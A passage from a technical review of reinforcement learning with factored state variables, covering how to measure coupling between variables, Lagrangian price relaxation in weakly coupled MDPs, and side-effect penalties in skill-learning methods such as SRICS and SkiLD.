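However, relative gains miss coupling that goes only one way. Suppose $y_1 = u_1 + 2u_2$ and $y_2 = u_2$. Using $u_2$ to change $y_2$ by 1 also changes $y_1$ by 2, a side effect a designer might want to prevent. But the relative gains are 1, the same as with no coupling, because holding $y_1$ fixed does not weaken the effect of $u_2$ on $y_2$. The agent can cancel the side effect with $u_1$, but only if it has such an input. With only one heating unit for both rooms, it couldn't warm one room alone.

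Coupling can also depend on how fast the agent acts. In the textbook's example of a pressurised vessel that separates oil and gas, liquid volume and pressure have no two-way interaction when changes are very slow or very fast. At intermediate speeds, the relative gain falls to about 0.25, and swapping which valve controls which variable works better. Two variables that a skill can control separately over a thousand steps might therefore interfere with each other over twenty steps.

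### Coupling that varies from state to state

*A New Measure of Process Interaction in Time Domain Dynamics* (2013) notes that the relative gain array describes a linear process that does not change over time. Engineers approximate any other process near one operating point, and the array can differ at another. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives the example of a plant that mixes sugar and water to make a soft drink. The relative gain between the flow of sugar and the total amount of drink equals the fraction of sugar in the mixture. At 20% sugar, the plant should control the amount with water and the sweetness with sugar, but at 80% sugar the same plant should do the opposite.

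Contact between objects is a more extreme case. Suppose a robot touches a box in 1% of states, and pushing the box always moves it. Worst-case measures depend only on that 1%. The interaction strength $C_{ij}$ from the robot to the box is 1, and a model without the arrow between them can have a total variation gap of 1, although it is right in the other 99% of states. An average over all states would be 0.01, which makes the box look safe to ignore. The relative gain array cannot be calculated in a typical state, because no input moves the box there, so the gain matrix has a row of zeros.

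In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) use a model in which the variables that affect another variable's next value can change with the current state and action. For example, a box's next position can depend on the box alone when the robot is far away, and on both when they touch. They aim to learn policies with worst-case guarantees from fewer samples, so they record where each dependence applies but don't measure the overall strength of the coupling.

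A designer could calculate the interaction strength in each state and weight it by how often the agent visits that state, but these weights would change during training. A robot that moves at random might touch the box in 1% of its steps, while one that has learned to push it might touch it in half of them. Coupling measured before training could therefore be near zero for two variables that the finished skill moves together most of the time.

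## What can be done when variables are strongly coupled?

The best remedy depends on how the variables are coupled, though no remedy lets the agent reach states that its actions cannot produce. If the variables only compete for a shared budget, the designer can add a penalty for using the budget and then optimize each variable separately. If they affect one another directly, the designer has to give up more of the per-variable design, for example by letting a skill disturb certain variables or by choosing different variables.

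### A price on the shared budget

Suppose a pump and a fan share a generator that can run only one of them. Running the pump is worth 5 and running the fan is worth 3. Instead of comparing the two, the designer can charge a price for the generator and let a separate planner for each machine decide whether to pay:

| Price | Who pays | Net gain | Net gain plus the price of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
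| 0 | both | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | both | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | the pump | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | nobody | 0 | 6 |

Any price between 3 and 5 gives the right choice. The last column never falls below 5, the best total the generator allows, because an allowed choice uses at most one unit, so adding back the price of one unit at least covers what the machines are charged. Each entry is therefore an upper bound on the best total, and the lowest entry is the tightest. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, and replacing a limit with a charge is called Lagrangian relaxation.

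The same idea works over time in a weakly coupled MDP. El Shar and Jiang define this as a set of subproblems, each with its own state, action and reward. The subproblems are linked only by limits on their combined action and by outside conditions that nobody controls, such as the cost of electricity. In *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, Parr (2013, originally from 1998) uses the term differently, for regions of the state space that connect through only a few states, like rooms joined by doors.

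If $p$ is the price of one unit of the budget, then for every action within the budget

$$Q^*(x,a) \;\le\; p\,B + \sum_i Q_i^p(x_i,a_i)$$

$B$ is the expected discounted total of the budget, and $Q_i^p$ is the optimal Q-function of subproblem $i$ when it is solved on its own, with $p$ subtracted from its reward for each unit of the budget it uses. Ten subproblems with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions, but the planner for each subproblem chooses among only three.

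Prices work less well when the subproblems need the budget in large, indivisible amounts. Suppose the generator supplies 3 units, and two pumps each need 2 units and are each worth 5. Only one can run, so the best total is 5. But both planners will choose to run their pumps if the price is below 2.5 per unit, and neither will if it is above, so no price leads to the right choice without a rule for breaking ties. The lowest upper bound that any price gives on the total is 7.5.

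El Shar and Jiang therefore use the bound only as a guide. In their weakly coupled deep Q-networks, one network learns the subproblems' Q-values for several values of the Lagrange multiplier. A second network learns Q-values for the whole problem and is penalized in training whenever an estimate exceeds the lowest of the resulting upper bounds. A simpler, tabular version lowers any such estimate to the bound. They prove that this version converges to the true optimal Q-values if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Under those conditions, a loose bound may slow learning but does not change the Q-values the learner ends up with.

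The bound can help early because the subproblems can be learned quickly. Three subproblems, each with three states and two actions, have 216 joint combinations of state and action, but six well-chosen combinations cover every state-action pair in each subproblem. El Shar and Jiang tested their methods on charging electric cars, controlling stocks of ten products and matching advertisements to six advertisers. Over five runs per method, theirs earned the highest average reward on all three problems. But in the charging problem, a method that simply followed the priced subproblems was almost as good by the end of training.

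The designer also has to find the Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) raises the multiplier when the current policy uses more than the budget and lowers it when the policy uses less. The method improves the policy by only one step between these changes, so each round takes little computation, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of subproblems. After $T$ rounds, the error is at most on the order of $\log(T)/\sqrt{T}$.

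The method from Chen and colleagues keeps the policy within the budget only on average over time, so the designer still has to adjust the policy if the generator can never run two machines at once. In a test on assigning customers to servers, the adjusted policies did at least as well as the best existing rules. A designer could set a side-effects penalty in the same way, by choosing an acceptable average side effect and raising the penalty until the skill meets it, although Chen and colleagues did not test skills.

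A single price can also give a loose bound when a shortage is temporary. Take the two unconnected machines from earlier, with both down and one reboot allowed per step. Only the first step has a shortage. A constant price $p$ adds $10p$ to the bound for the budget over all steps but subtracts only $2p$ for the two reboots. The best constant price is therefore zero, which gives a bound of 18. A price of 0.9 at the first step and zero afterwards gives 17.1, which is the true value.

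*Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (Adelman, Olivares-Nadal and Xie, 2026) uses a separate price for each step in a model of a scarce treatment. Its final rule treats a patient if the estimated long-term benefit exceeds a threshold. In simulations based on 2018 data from US public health insurance, this rule gave patients more days at home than a rule that considered only the immediate benefit. At the longest horizon tested, the gain was over 1,500 days a year per 1,000 patients. The model also limits the death rate, so the policy cannot exceed that limit to achieve other gains.

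Penalizing each subproblem's use of a shared budget is enough only when the subproblems don't affect one another's next states. It would not help the robot that needs a crowbar to open a crate, because the crowbar's position determines what the robot can do to the crate.

### Planners that pay one another

Guestrin and Gordon extend reward transfers to variables that affect one another. Each of their planners handles a small group of variables and treats any outside variable that the group depends on as if it could choose that variable's value. To keep these choices realistic, the planner must transfer reward for the values it chooses to the planner that controls the variable. A transfer can also be negative, so a planner loses reward if its actions hurt a neighbour.

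Their problem with a machine $x$ and a product $y$ shows how this works. With no payments at first, the planner for $x$ keeps the machine off to avoid the running cost of 3, while the planner for $y$ assumes the machine is on. A small linear program compares how often each plan sets $x$ to 1 and, because the frequencies differ, introduces a very large payment for $x = 1$. The payment is too large, so the plan for $x$ now has the machine on and the plan for $y$ has it off. In the next round, the payment settles at 9 and the machine runs.

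Both planners would choose to have the machine on with any payment between 3 and 9, but only 9 gives the right values. With a payment of 5, their values for the state where $x$ and $y$ are both 0 add up to 58, but the true value is 54. The total is too high because the planner for $y$ acts as if $x$ could be 1 immediately. Raising the payment to 9 lowers the total to 54, just as a better price lowers the bound in the generator example.

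Guestrin and Gordon prove that the payments stop changing after a finite number of rounds. The result matches that of a central planner using approximate linear programming with one value term for each group of variables. It may not be optimal, because the true value may not be a sum of such terms, as in the earlier example $10y + 90xz$.

The planners also have to form a tree. If two of them use the same variable, every planner on the path between them must include it too, so a densely connected problem leads to large groups. In return, no planner needs a model of the whole system, and identical parts, such as the cylinders of an engine, can reuse one another's plans. The paper has a worked example but no experiments. It argues that the policies should be good because the central method had produced good ones on other problems.

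### Letting a skill disturb what it needs

A skill's side-effects penalty can leave out the variables that the skill has to move. Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang (2021), in *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals*, do this for a simulated robot arm that moves pucks on a table. Their method, SRICS, first learns which objects affect which. A random policy collects 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, and a neural network learns from them to predict how each object will move. The training discourages the network from using a connection between two objects unless the connection improves its predictions. The connections that the network uses often enough become arrows in a graph.

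For each target object $i$, SRICS finds the set $P_i$ of objects that lie on a path from the agent's action to the target. The skill may move these freely. When the target is a puck, for example, the arm is exempt but an unrelated puck is not. Until the target reaches its goal position $g_i$, the reward is

$$r_i = -\|x_i' - g_i\| + \alpha\,(\mathrm{sel}_i - 1), \qquad \mathrm{sel}_i = \frac{\|x_i' - x_i\|}{\sum_{j \notin P_i} \|x_j' - x_j\|}$$

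The selectivity $\mathrm{sel}_i$ works as in Bengio and colleagues' method, except that it ignores the exempt objects. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.25$, a selectivity of 0.75 lowers the robot's reward by about 0.06 at that step. Once the target has reached its goal, the reward directly penalises the movement of other non-exempt objects.

SRICS also uses the graph to order the goals, starting with the objects furthest from the action. The robot therefore arranges the pucks before it moves its arm to the arm's own goal. Brafman and Domshlak's example of the cupboard and the power switch follows the same principle. If the graph has no cycles and every skill earns its maximum reward, later skills do not disturb earlier results.

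With three and four pucks, SRICS brought the objects and the arm closer to their goals than three other methods did, over five runs each. One of these also gave each object its own goal, but chose the order at random and had no selectivity reward. Another pursued all the goals together and learned only to position the arm. With six objects of different shapes and weights, SRICS still made progress, while the random-order method did little better than chance. SRICS performed significantly worse when Zadaianchuk and colleagues removed the selectivity reward. They found that the order of the goals mattered too.

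However, exempt objects have no protection. If the robot can push a puck with a vase, the vase may count as a tool, and the penalty then won't cover any damage to it. Exemptions also weaken the method when two objects affect each other. If a spring joins two pucks, each lies on a path to the other, so a skill for either one may disturb the other without penalty, and the graph doesn't determine which should come first. SRICS did better than the other methods in a test with a spring, but its guarantee doesn't apply there. The graph may also miss rare interactions, since it comes from random behaviour. Zadaianchuk and colleagues expect more active exploration to improve it.

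### Rewarding the interaction itself

SkiLD goes further from the per-variable design by making an interaction the target of the skill. Each skill label contains a graph $g$ of which variables should affect which, and a number $b$ that distinguishes different ways of producing that graph. The reward at each step is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[g_{\text{induced}} = g]\,\big(1 + \lambda \log q(b \mid x, g)\big)$$

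The indicator is 1 if the interactions at that step match the graph exactly, and 0 otherwise. The discriminator $q$ estimates $b$ from the state, as in DIAYN, so the agent might learn to hammer a nail into different places. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on variety and is unrelated to side effects.

To find out which variables interacted, Wang and colleagues train a model to predict the next state. They compare the probability it assigns to what happened with and without each variable as an input. If the nail's movement is much more likely when the hammer is an input, the hammer affected the nail at that step.

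An environment with six variables has 42 possible arrows, including those from the action, and therefore over four trillion graphs, most of them impossible to produce, so SkiLD trains the agent to produce only graphs that have already occurred. A separate policy chooses among them and receives a reward of $1/\sqrt{C}$ for a graph that has occurred $C$ times, which directs practice towards rare interactions. Mastering one interaction, such as picking up a hammer, can lead the agent to others, such as hitting a nail.

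Wang and colleagues tested SkiLD in simulated households. After ten million steps of practice without a task, an agent choosing among its SkiLD skills at random sometimes soaked a rag in a sink and cleaned a car with it. DIAYN's skills handled only one object at a time, such as by picking up the rag. SkiLD later did best on nine of ten tasks, with five runs per method. It was the only method that ever cleaned the dirty rag with soap or cut a peach with a knife, though it was far from mastering either task. Without the graphs, the agent had no success.

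These results are strong evidence that rewarding interactions helps an agent discover useful behaviour, but SkiLD gives only weak protection against side effects. Because the whole graph has to match, the robot earns nothing on a step where it also knocks over a cup, but it can earn the full reward again on the next step, while the cup is still on its side. The method also depends on detecting interactions accurately.

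The air-hockey method of Shen and colleagues keeps a single target variable and only adds training on states near contact. Their analysis shows that these states matter because the puck moves on its own after a hit, so the robot cannot correct a mistake. An error in the agent's estimate of what a hit does therefore carries over to its estimate of where the puck will end up.

Shen and colleagues' method helped most when contact was rare or had to be precise. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the success rate rose from 30.5% with the best earlier method to 57%. On a pushing task, the success rate fell from 75% to 73%. They report an average improvement of 19.8% in simulation, but this matches the average over only the ten tasks that improved. Including the pushing task lowers the average to about 17.8%.

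### Merging variables or learning new ones

If two variables can hardly change separately, the designer can merge them into one. A value function can then include products such as $xz$, and a skill that targets the pair is not penalized for changing both. This requires a larger table, since merging five variables with ten values each creates one variable with 100,000 values. The designer also can no longer protect one variable from the side effects of a skill that targets the other. In MudWorld, merging the treasure with the agent's muddiness would remove both the penalty for getting muddy and the treasure skill's incentive to wash.

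An agent can also learn variables that are easier to control separately. *From Pixels to Factors* describes a method for an agent that receives only images, and illustrates it with a lamp that has one switch for power and another for colour. Pressing the power switch changes whether the lamp is on, while its colour behaves as it would have if nobody had touched anything. The method therefore compares what happens after each action with what happens after doing nothing:

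$$\log \frac{T(s' \mid s,a)}{T(s' \mid s,a_0)} = \log \frac{T_j(s_j' \mid s,a)}{T_j(s_j' \mid s,a_0)}$$

Here $T$ is the transition probability, $a_0$ means doing nothing, and $j$ is the one variable that the action affects. The other variables cancel out of the ratio. The agent sees images instead of $s$, but the ratio is the same for images, so the agent can estimate it by learning to classify which action led to each change.

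The paper proves that this can recover the true variables, apart from their order and scales. Every variable must respond to some action in some state in a way that differs from its natural behaviour, and the learned solution must be sparse, with each action's effect appearing in only one learned variable. The paper conjectures that training encourages this sparsity, but does not prove it.

On image versions of three standard test problems, the method separated the controllable variables better than earlier methods. The separation was far from perfect in the hardest problem, where the agent uses a key to open a door. The learned variables predicted their matching true variables with an average score of 0.565, where 1 is perfect. Their highest scores for a different true variable averaged 0.25, where 0 is ideal. Part of the shortfall is expected, because the agent cannot move the door and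 so cannot isolate its position. Leaving out the comparison with doing nothing lowered the first score only to 0.508, a drop smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence that the method works because of this comparison is fairly weak.

Even when the method identifies a variable separately, the agent may not be able to control it separately. In one test, where a taxi carries passengers, the method can represent the positions of the taxi and a passenger with different variables, but the passenger still moves only when the taxi does. The paper measures how well the method recovers the variables but does not use them to train skills.

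The two heated rooms show how little new variables can change. Each unit warms its own room by 1 degree and the other room by 0.9. Suppose the designer replaces the two temperatures with their sum and difference, and does the same for the settings of the units:

$$y_1 + y_2 = 1.9\,(u_1 + u_2), \qquad y_1 - y_2 = 0.1\,(u_1 - u_2)$$

The new variables are completely decoupled, and both relative gains are 1, but the difference is still hard to change. If neither setting can move by more than 1, the agent can warm both rooms by 1.9 degrees, but it can make one room at most 0.2 degrees warmer than the other. Warming room 1 by 1 degree without changing room 2's temperature still requires settings of about 5.3 and −4.7. The new variables therefore suit an owner who wants the whole house warmer, but they don't help one who wants a warm study and a cool bedroom.
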